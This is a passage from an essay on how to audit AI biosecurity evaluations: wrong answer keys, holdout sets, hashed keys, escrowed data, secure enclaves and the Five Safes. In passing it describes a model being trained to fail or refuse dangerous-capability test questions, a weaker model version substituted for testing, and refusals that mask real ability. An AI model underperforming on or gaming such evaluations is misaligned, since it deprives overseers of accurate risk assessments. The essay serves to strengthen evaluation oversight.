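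Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) replied in *Humanity's Last Exam* with another expert review. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to the one FutureHouse used. They also point out that expert physicians often disagree about complex cases.

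The reply explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%, and disagreement doesn't prove error. But under the exam's instructions, questions were supposed to have one objectively correct answer, and by that standard even 18% is a lot. A published error rate is also hard to interpret without the rule used to count errors. If three competent reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound answer, a rule that requires only one dissent flags 27% of sound questions, while a majority rule flags about 3%.

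None of these percentages carries over directly to the VCT, whose makers described a more thorough review than five minutes a question.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Outsiders could audit Humanity's Last Exam because it was public. Only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, are public. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them and that a human review would follow.

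Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath on June 12. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Anyone can check that figure against the changelog, which lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in the main set, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in the hardest tier. Together, these make up 147 of the original 350 problems.

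Answer keys should be easy to write for mathematics. Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, and a proof can settle a dispute about it. Virologists who disagree about a failed experiment may have only their experience to go on unless someone repeats it. Epoch's correction therefore suggests that writing and vetting by experts is not enough reason to trust an unaudited biology key.

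Epoch also showed that an evaluator can find and fix errors in a private test, and disclose how many there were, without publishing the test. Epoch rechecked its own problems with better tools, so this was not an outside audit. Outsiders can confirm the number of errors from the changelog, but they cannot confirm that the new answers are right. Backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

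### What wrong keys do to a score

A simple model explains why scores would move that way. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions, and *g* the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then

observed score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eg*

Suppose a developer will apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores at least 0.8. A model with *a* = 0.9 should reach that threshold. But if a fifth of the keys are wrong and the model matches 5% of them, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, and the developer concludes that the model doesn't need the stronger safeguards. The next table keeps *a* and *g* the same and varies the share of wrong keys, using the error estimates from the two benchmarks and some round numbers.

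| Wrong keys | Observed score | Reaches 0.8? | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.82 | Yes | 0.91 |
| 18% (Phan and colleagues, biology, chemistry and health) | 0.75 | No | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.73 | No | 0.81 |
| 29% (FutureHouse, chemistry and biology) | 0.65 | No | 0.72 |
| 42% (FrontierMath, if every error had affected the key) | 0.54 | No | 0.60 |

With these values, the verdict changes once about 12% of the answer keys are wrong. If 29% are wrong, even a model that answered every question correctly would score below the threshold.

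When some answer keys are wrong, comparisons between test-takers are more reliable than absolute scores. If two test-takers match wrong keys equally often, the errors multiply the gap between them by 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of keys that are wrong. This shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it. o3 outscored the virologists by 21.7 points. If a fifth of the VCT's keys were wrong, o3's lead on sound questions would be about 27 points. So wrong keys are unlikely to explain the lead, but they matter a great deal for a rule that depends on a particular score.

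Wrong keys can also make a model look better than it is when *g* is larger than *a*. FutureHouse's forum post describes a pharmacy question where, according to the exam's key, a single-dose ampule is usable for one hour after opening. FutureHouse read the standard as requiring immediate use, and suspected that the question's author had relied on a misleading slide that AI research tools also tend to repeat. A model that had learned the same mistake would get the point. With *a* = 0.3, *g* = 0.6 and a fifth of keys wrong, the observed score is 0.36, a mild false alarm.

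As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. With *e* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.05, wrong keys produce about a third of the answers that the grader marks wrong at *a* = 0.5, and 70% at *a* = 0.9. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as pretty much saturated, meaning that models have little room left to improve. On such a test, the questions that the best models still "fail" are a good place to look for mistakes in the key.

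### Holdout sets and SecureBio's tests of 2026

SecureBio keeps holdout sets of questions that it never shares, and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other questions. A model that does much better on the other questions may have seen them in training. SecureBio also plants canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked material easier to find.

The comparison works only if the holdout set is large enough. Suppose a model scores about 50% on both 322 ordinary questions and 60 holdout questions. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a 10-point increase in the ordinary score from leaked questions could go undetected. SecureBio's published principles don't specify the sizes of its holdout sets or how big a mismatch would concern it.

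Even a large holdout set doesn't reveal errors in the questions or their answer keys. If the same experts wrote the holdout set and the rest of the test by the same process, both will have about the same share of wrong keys, and the two scores will match while both are too low. Secrecy makes a holdout set good at detecting leaks, but it also keeps outside experts from checking the questions. An evaluator can choose the holdout questions at random, let outsiders audit the others, and assume a similar error rate in both sets. It can also retire old holdout questions and hand them over for checking.

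Known mistakes in the answer key can also help detect a model that has memorized it. If a model reproduces several wrong answers that no virologist would give, the key has probably leaked.

In April 2026, SecureBio (2026) had a week's access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, with the external filters on biological content switched off. The newer version scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken it, and refused no questions. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, and the narrow margin presumably covers only variation between runs. The uncertainty from errors in the answer key could be far larger. If 20% of the keys were wrong and the model's answers matched 5% of those, its accuracy on the questions with correct keys would be about 64%.

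SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's next model a score of about 54% on the VCT, again above every expert. The model also scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 according to the report. That implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio's April report gave it 53.2%. The later summary doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a newer version of the model, different settings or a revised marking scheme. Listing the version of the test and its answer key beside every score would at least let readers check whether the marking scheme had changed.

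Checking the answer key would not have helped with refusals. GPT-5.5 often declined parts of a protein-design test, and SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few runs that remained. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version without learned refusals, which set a new high score on a task that the ordinary launch candidate refused outright. Even with a perfect answer key, that refusal would have counted as a failure, although the underlying model had the ability.

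### Hashed answer keys

The hash function from the previous section can also hide an answer key while letting anyone use it. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes a test with public questions and hashed answers:

1. Experts write questions and answers. They hash each answer together with its question and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the answers. The experts hash their own answers in the same way, or leave a blank if they aren't confident.
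3. The auditor discards questions with too few answers, and questions on which the hashes don't agree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer hashes its model's answer to each question and counts the matches.

The auditor never sees a readable answer. In step 2, experts check the key by answering one another's questions without seeing the proposed solutions. This should catch one person's mistake, but not a mistake they all share. The step will also discard some good questions, because two spellings of the same chemical name give completely different hashes.

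An attacker can guess answers and hash each one. To slow this down, Bricman suggests a hash that takes one processor core about a minute to compute, so testing 10,000 candidate answers would take about a week. But a question with five options, one or more of which may be correct, has only 31 possible answers, and an attacker could try them all in about half an hour. The method therefore suits questions with short, obscure answers much better than questions about laboratory troubleshooting. It also leaves the questions public, although they may be hazardous, and doesn't stop a developer from lying about its model's score.

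Hashing makes item errors harder to prove after the test is released. If the oganesson question had a hashed key, a chemist who answered "radon" would see only that her hash didn't match. The key might be wrong, or it might be "Radon" with a capital letter. She could hash "oganesson" to confirm that the key was wrong, but this is the same guessing attack that the hash is meant to prevent. It wouldn't work for questions whose answers are hard to guess, because the wrong key would be hard to guess too. Running private questions inside a secure enclave, protected hardware whose operator cannot read what it processes, would also hide a wrong key.

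Evaluators can also use questions without an answer key. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts with no reference answers, which makes the set less hazardous to share. In the pilot, 15 experts rated a model's responses for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. This approach avoids answer-key errors, but experts must mark each new model's responses and can make scoring errors.

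### A protocol for auditing a private key

The simplest audit would ask two outside virologists to answer each VCT question and flag it if either disagreed with the key. This would fail badly. Specialists matched the key only 22.1% of the time, so if their answers were independent, both would match it on about 5% of questions and the audit would flag the other 95%. The outsiders need to answer blind and then, in a separate step, compare their answer with the key. A workable version might go like this:

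1. **Freeze the material.** The evaluator publishes hashes of the questions, key, marking rules and stored model answers, so that nobody can quietly repair the key before the audit.
2. **Choose the questions.** A public source of random numbers selects 100 of the 322. The auditors separately add every question on which several strong models agree with one another and disagree with the key. These extra questions will probably contain more errors, so they stay out of the estimated error rate.
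3. **Answer blind.** Two outside experts answer each question without seeing the key or any model's answer. A body other than the evaluator chooses them and pays them the same whatever they find. They have time to consult the literature, and they may answer that the question has no single right answer.
4. **Compare.** Each expert then sees the key beside the best competing answer, in random order and without labels, and says which one the evidence supports. For multiple-response questions, the experts do this option by option.
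5. **Adjudicate.** If either expert rejects the key or calls the question ambiguous, a third outsider reads both sets of reasons and classes the question as sound, ambiguous or wrong.
6. **Publish the rate.** The public report gives the number of questions checked, the number in each class, and the rule for deciding. None of this needs to contain any biology.
7. **Rescore.** The evaluator corrects or removes the faulty questions and marks the stored answers of every model and every human expert again. It publishes the old and new scores and says whether any model has crossed a threshold.

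The random selection matters because an audit of disputed questions alone can raise the models' scores but not lower them, since it would never find a question where the model and the key share a mistake. The outsiders matter for a similar reason. AI tools can help find suspicious questions, as they did for FrontierMath, but if models rewrote the key, the evaluator would partly be grading them on their agreement with one another.

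Suppose the audit finds 15 wrong keys in its random sample of 100. The estimated error rate for the whole test is then 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 21%. The evaluator can fix those 15, but the 222 questions outside the sample probably contain about 33 more, minus any the auditors already caught among the disputed questions. If GPT-5.5 matched 5% of the wrong keys, its original score of 52.0% would imply an accuracy between 57% and 64% on correctly keyed questions. If a threshold lies inside that range, the evaluator should check the rest of the test before anyone relies on the verdict.

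Independent checking takes a modest amount of work. If two experts answer each of 100 questions, at half an hour per answer, they spend 100 hours in total, plus the time for comparison and adjudication. Each expert needs to see only the questions in her own specialty, which limits how much any one person could leak.

Evaluators may be reluctant to publish their error rates, because one that announces a 15% error rate looks worse than a rival that has never checked, even though its scores are now more reliable. Developers and governments that commission tests could remove this disadvantage by requiring an audited error rate from every evaluator. SecureBio already promises to publish errata when it finds mistakes in its reports, and a scheduled audit would give it a regular way to find them.

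## Hazardous methods held by a third party: the Paraphrase Project

A private answer key can be audited only if the evaluator agrees. Escrow makes later checks less dependent on the evaluator's goodwill. The evaluator deposits the withheld material with a third party, who releases it under agreed conditions, so a skeptic can apply to that party for access even years later. One of the best-documented examples comes from the related field of DNA order screening.

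Companies that make DNA to order screen each request to stop customers from buying the genetic code for something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI protein-design software could produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening software did not reliably detect, and that updating the screening software greatly improved detection. The researchers, from Microsoft, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and several other organizations, called their work the Paraphrase Project. They published the study in *Science* but deposited the most sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

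### Deciding what to withhold

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a patch for the problem within a week or two. The team then spent a year and a half to two years working out what to publish and how.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience described part of that process at a US National Academies workshop, the proceedings of which were published as *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Before the first public report, reviewers' opinions on what was too dangerous to share varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The least risk-tolerant reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because information was removed until every reviewer was satisfied.

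That rule favors removal. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless detail, at least one objects 65% of the time. Real reviewers share some of their worries, so the true figure would be lower, but under this rule adding a reviewer can never reduce what is removed. There is also no good way to discover afterwards that a removal was a mistake. Diggans pointed out that nobody can make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would work as weapons. He asked for shared categories of information hazard, so that reviewers could at least discuss the same thing. Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that his company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily, possibly because the company had asked them to consider concrete, immediate risks.

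The peer reviewers at *Science*, however, asked for some of the details that the authors had withheld, and the authors responded with the escrow scheme. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and the technical lead at IBBIS, said in the podcast that the team also asked how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do. By her account, the final paper restored a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint. Escrow may therefore increase what the public sees, because a cautious reviewer can accept more openness when the most dangerous material can be held elsewhere.

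### The terms of the deposit

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and another co-author, set out the scheme in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, and Alexanian added details in the podcast.

| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| What did the authors deposit? | The redesigned protein sequences, the screening results for them, and the code |
| What are the tiers? | In rising order of concern: the sequences alone; the sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged; the code |
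| Who may apply? | Researchers who state their identity, affiliation and intended use; someone without a recognizable institution can explain why |
| Who decides? | A committee of biosecurity experts, through IBBIS |
| What happens after a refusal? | The applicant receives the reasons and can dispute them |
| What does a user sign? | A tailored usage agreement that includes non-disclosure terms |
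| Who pays? | Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund storage and access in perpetuity |
| What if IBBIS closes? | Another trusted organization takes over |
| What if the hazard lapses? | The scheme provides for declassification |

The endowment is sensible because a custodian that needed a new grant from Microsoft every year might hesitate to give access to Microsoft's critics. Alexanian said that the team had thought about what should rule an applicant out, and expected most people with a legitimate reason to get access. Giving these people access matters for catching errors, because the most useful applicant may be someone the authors would never have invited.

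However, IBBIS is not a fully independent custodian. If someone challenged the paper, IBBIS would handle a request to check its own technical lead's work. It also has a role in DNA synthesis screening. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes its launch in February 2024 as a long-term home for a DNA screening system. This doesn't suggest that IBBIS would treat a critic unfairly, and an organization without its expertise would struggle to judge applications. But an escrow for AI evaluations should keep a study's authors and their colleagues out of decisions about who can access it, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the custodian.

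The non-disclosure terms also have to let a user who finds a mistake publish the corrected figure and explain the correction, omitting only the hazardous details. If the authors could veto publication, the deposit would mainly be useful to people who agreed with them.

### What escrow does for errors

With the deposited files, an approved user could recount the flagged sequences, rerun the code and look for results the paper left out. That could expose analysis errors and some selective reporting. But these checks happen only if somebody applies, and academics get little credit for spending months confirming another team's numbers, especially under a non-disclosure agreement.

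In the introduction's example, a finding has a 20% chance of a serious error. If a commissioned check that catches 80% of such errors finds nothing, that chance falls to about 5%. If the same material is instead held in escrow, there might be a 20% chance that a competent skeptic applies and an 80% chance that the committee approves the request. If the skeptic would also catch 80% of such errors, the chance of catching one that exists is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. When no correction appears, the chance of a serious error then falls only to about 18%.

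There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used the Paraphrase deposit to check the paper. In their published accounts, Microsoft and the authors don't say how many requests were made or approved, and they mention no corrections. When the paper came out, Alexanian said she hoped a number of people would get access, or explain what had gone wrong if they tried and failed.

Nine months later, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reused part of the original data to give the patched software a harder test. Two of the four screening tools performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than their predecessors. The sensitive data was again left with IBBIS. The study was useful, but it wasn't an independent reanalysis. All twelve of the *Science* paper's authors took part, with one newcomer,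 and they used dangerous-protein variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged, so a mistake in the original detection rates could easily have survived.

The same article cites a laboratory study that bears on a more important doubt, whether the redesigned proteins would work at all. The original team had only computer predictions. Using harmless proteins, the laboratory researchers found evidence that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both function and escape the updated screening. A skeptic could not have learned this from the files at IBBIS, which contain no laboratory results. Escrow helps people reanalyze existing data, but finding out whether the predicted danger was real required new data. How far results from harmless proteins apply to dangerous ones is still a matter of judgment.

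When no one has reported an error, an outsider currently can't tell whether nobody has applied for access, the committee has turned people away, or several users have rerun the analysis and found it sound. A custodian could at least make this clearer by publishing a yearly count of applications, refusals with reasons, and completed reanalyses, which would contain no biological information.

### Tiered access to biological data

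Several groups want tiers like these for much more than one paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model how viruses with pandemic potential become more dangerous than their known forms. Controls tighten with each level, and for especially sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure environment instead of receiving a copy of the data. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

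Bloomfield and colleagues base this on early evidence that models trained without certain virus data do worse on virus-related tasks, and they call their assignment of data to levels preliminary. A policy article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), likewise proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data, which governments would regularly reassess.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies tiers to the software instead. How strictly a provider controls access depends on the tool's risk and the kind of access the user wants, and NTI argues that the same controls make it possible to oversee how people use the tools. A memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) has a broader aim. It asks for federal infrastructure that would secure sensitive data and also make biological data in general easier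 to use, since American data is now scattered across incompatible systems.

The proposals leave open how much to restrict and who should pay. At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for open science by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Jaime Yassif, then at NTI, warned that tiered systems would cost a lot of money, which academics and small startups don't have, and wanted governments to help pay. An evaluator with a handful of staff can't endow a custodian as Microsoft did. It also can't count on an ordinary archive to take the files. Dryad, a general repository for research data, told the workshop that its curators check every submission for sensitive material and refer authors elsewhere if the curators decide not to publish the submission.

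All these schemes sort material by how someone might misuse it, but an evaluator who wants errors found should also sort it by what each checker needs to see. In the Paraphrase deposit, the second tier is more sensitive than the first because it links each sequence to its screening result. An AI evaluator can often remove such a link by storing the scores under random question numbers, apart from the questions. A statistician could then check the averages and confidence intervals after a simple application, and only the virologist checking the answer key would need the hazardous text.

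### What an AI evaluator would deposit

| Item | What to include | Errors a reviewer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every question and task, the reference answers, and the standing instructions given to the model | Item errors, elicitation errors |
| Transcripts | Full outputs, tool use and refusals from every run, including abandoned runs | Scoring errors, elicitation errors, selective reporting |
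| Model version | The exact version, its settings, time and token limits, and the safeguards in force | Elicitation errors, comparisons between unlike versions |
| Grading rules | Every version of the marking scheme, with the instructions to human and automated graders | Scoring errors |
| Raw scores | Each grader's mark for each answer, before any averaging or exclusions | Scoring errors, analysis errors, selective reporting |
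| Code | The software that ran the model and the software that calculated the results | Elicitation errors, analysis errors |

An uplift study would add the participants' answers and group assignments, without their names. In any evaluation, the reviewer also needs the reasoning from the scores to the verdict about risk, or errors in that reasoning will go unnoticed.

A complete deposit would let reviewers resolve some small discrepancies quickly. For example, SecureBio's two reports imply different World-Class Bio scores for GPT-5.5, and a reviewer with the model versions, grading rules and raw scores for both reports could probably find the reason in an afternoon.

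Abandoned runs are the easiest item to leave out, and their absence is the hardest for a reviewer to notice. If an evaluator ran a test five times and deposited only one run, the files would still look in order. The developer's usage logs could confirm the number of runs, but they are weaker evidence when the developer is also the evaluator.

Preserving access to the model is harder. The Paraphrase Project used open-source tools, so an approved user can run the same software years later. An evaluation of a closed model can be rerun only while the developer keeps that exact version available. After the developer retires it, a reviewer can still re-mark the transcripts and recalculate the results, but she can't test properly for elicitation error, because she can't try a better prompt, allow more time or retest the questions that the model refused. For example, she could count GPT-5.5's refusals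 on the protein-design test from the transcripts, but she would need the model to find out what it could have done. Testing its successor wouldn't settle this, because a higher score might only mean that the newer model is better.

Depositing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would solve this in principle. But the weights are a developer's most valuable property and could be more dangerous than everything else in the deposit. It would be more realistic to require the developer to keep the tested version available to approved reviewers for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The developer could also publish a hash of the weights at the time of the evaluation. Reviewers who use the model over the internet can't compute the hash themselves, so someone with access to the developer's servers would have to confirm that it still matches.

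The custodian could also pay an outside reviewer to open the deposit before the evaluation comes out, so that the check no longer depends on a volunteer. The reviewer would reproduce the main result from the files and spend some time trying to elicit stronger performance from the model. She would discover missing transcripts while the evaluator could still supply them, and test the model while it was still running.

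## Secure enclaves and the Five Safes: a trial with the UK AI Security Institute

A reviewer looking for elicitation errors has to put the test questions to the model. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the evaluator may not want to hand over the questions. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can hide each side's data from the other and from the machine's operator, so it might let them run the test anyway. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

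### Why evaluators want privacy from developers

Developers have reason to protect their models' weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need protection too but seldom get it. Outside evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers offer to keep no records, but evaluators may be unable to verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

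A developer that recorded the questions could use them to inflate its next model's score or, on a test of dangerous abilities, to lower the score by training the model to fail or refuse those questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this second kind of cheating to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an official emissions test and behaved differently on the road. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need to detect one. Government evaluators may have another reason to keep their questions private, since the questions can contain information that bears on national security.

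Bucknall and colleagues define the mutual privacy problem using sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ be the same with the roles reversed. The problem arises when *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ are both non-empty. For example, the evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, which the owner may prefer to keep vague. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and could get it by watching the evaluator's questions, but the evaluator may want to keep those private.

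### The trial step by step

The 2024 trial used a public model and public questions as stand-ins, so neither side risked a real secret (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

| | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a secret set |
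| Could read | The evaluation code | The model's architecture |
| Could not read, if the assets had been secret | The questions | The weights |
| Could approve or refuse | The connection to the enclave, the code, and the rules for using its data | The same |

The trial went like this:

1. Each organization set up a server holding its asset and a mock version, which had the same format but invented contents. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.
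2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions. The researcher submitted it with rules about what data could go in, what could come out, and how the code could run.
3. Both organizations reviewed the code and the rules, checked that the enclave was running the expected software, and signed their approval. A shared log recorded every action.
4. The servers sent the real assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher who had started the run, and shut down.

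The published account doesn't give GPT-2's score, which would mean little on five questions anyway. The organizers wanted to find out whether two organizations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) says that the evaluation ran in "under two hours" once the assets were in the enclave, which is consistent with OpenMined's timing but much less precise.

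### How attestation works

Attestation is the process by which an enclave shows outsiders what software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give a clear account of it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Attestation then takes three steps:

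1. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application.
2. The chip signs a report containing those hashes. The report also includes a random number that the user has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The user compares the hashes with those of the software that everyone agreed to run, and sends data only if they all match.

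A matching hash is useful only if the user knows what the software does. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can compile it into a file with the same hash. In OpenMined's system, the hashed software includes PySyft, an open-source program that runs evaluation code only after both sides approve it. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company can't read the data by inspecting the hardware.

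The software's hash doesn't identify the weights or the questions, because each side uploads those later. For a complete record, the approved code should hash both files and include the hashes in the signed result. The two sides could then show which program ran on which files and what output it gave.

They still couldn't show that the public uses the same model. A developer could submit a weaker version for testing, and the evaluator, who can't read the weights, would have trouble noticing. Beers and Toner mention checks against such substitution as future work. For example, the developer could run its public service in attested hardware too and show that the hash of the weights is the same.

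Enclaves help with the kind of selective reporting described in the previous section, where an evaluator deposits one run out of five and leaves no gap in the files. If only the evaluator has the questions and only the developer has the weights, every run needs approval from both, and the shared log records how many there were. Neither could quietly repeat the test and keep the result it liked. This doesn't work when the developer is also the evaluator.

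### Google DeepMind's pilots in 2026

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect any real confidential assets. Two later pilots did protect such assets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside organizations had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts.

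The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one pilot with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, and their topics included biological and chemical hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other pilot with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on both pilots, gives no scores.

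The report discloses three gaps. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders also could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

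In these pilots, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, even though the prompts were supposed to be hidden from it. There is no sign that Google looked at them. But enclaves are usually considered secure because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break them, so someone who distrusts Google has less reason to be reassured than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests.

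### A valid run of a flawed test

Neither attestation nor a hash check detects flawed questions or poor elicitation. An enclave running the introduction's boiling-point quiz would mark the right answer wrong, and the attestation would correctly show that the agreed code had done the marking. The enclave also can't prevent inference errors, because it plays no part in drawing conclusions about risk from the score.

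Mutual secrecy can make these errors harder to find. Suppose a token limit cuts off 20% of a model's answers, and the grader marks all of those wrong. If the model gets 70% of its complete answers right, its score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Anyone reading the answers would notice that some stop mid-sentence, and a random sample of ten would include at least one of these 89% of the time. But if the enclave releases only the score, and only to the evaluator, neither the evaluator nor the developer sees the cut-off answers, and 56% looks plausible.

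Finding wrong answer keys requires reading more questions. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a random sample of ten questions has a 40% chance of including at least one wrong key, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

Hidden code adds to the difficulty. In 2024 Anthropic could read the evaluation code, but newer versions of OpenMined's tools let each side redact parts of its code. The redacted parts can use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This restriction protects secrets but doesn't ensure that the code is correct. For example, a line that divides by the wrong number of questions would be allowed because it uses only ordinary arithmetic.

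Bucknall and colleagues report a case in which secrecy probably weakened a test. After the research group ARC, now METR, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that "we could have helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior" if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get most of that benefit from better access to the model and more information about it. The evaluator might have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but would keep its independence.

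That seems reasonable for elicitation, but it doesn't address wrong answer keys. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could accredit evaluators whose work is private. Accreditation might add legitimacy, but it would catch mistakes only if the accreditors read the questions and answers.

A more direct remedy is to let one vetted person read everything. The developer and the evaluator could choose her together and approve code that encrypts the full transcripts so that only she can open them. If she found the truncated answers, she could tell the developer to raise the token limit without revealing any questions. In AVERI's pilot, the institute's own staff decrypted and judged the model's responses, so they saw the questions and answers together. A reader from neither organization would add independence. For long transcripts, she could use Transect, an open-source tool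 from UK AISI that helps evaluators follow an AI agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss a similar neutral intermediary, but warn that developers might not want to give up that much control. A reader could also leak what she sees. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend training assessors to handle sensitive material and using contracts with clear penalties for disclosure and rules on conflicts of interest. They add that these measures must not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

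### The Five Safes in official statistics

Government statisticians have been letting outsiders read confidential records for more than twenty years. Around 2003, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) wanted academics to be able to analyze its microdata, which are records of individual people or businesses. Felix Ritchie, who worked there, devised a framework for managing the risk, now known as the Five Safes. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, put its parts as questions:

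- **Safe projects:** Is this an appropriate use of the data, with a public benefit and no excessive risk?
- **Safe people:** Who will use the data, and what skills do they have?
- **Safe settings:** How will they get access, and can they transfer the data elsewhere?
- **Safe data:** Can the data holder remove detail without making the data much less useful?
- **Safe outputs:** Do the published tables and other results protect confidentiality?

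The framework has spread well beyond the ONS to all forms of statistical dissemination, according to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025). The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* describes how the service's Secure Lab uses it to give approved researchers controlled access to sensitive data.

At a typical research data center, a researcher proposes a project and takes training. Once approved, she works with records without names on a secure system and can't download them. Trained staff check any table or chart before she takes it out. *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, a page from the UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), defines outputs as safe when they have passed this check.

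Suppose her table shows average income by village and occupation, and one village has a single vet. The table then reveals that vet's income, so the checker would ask her to merge some rows. Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal his or her income when combined. If one gives the total income of all 12 vets in the county and another gives the total for the 11 who live outside the village, anyone can subtract to find the village vet's income. Output checkers therefore need to consider earlier releases as well as the current table.

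### The Five Safes applied to an escrowed evaluation

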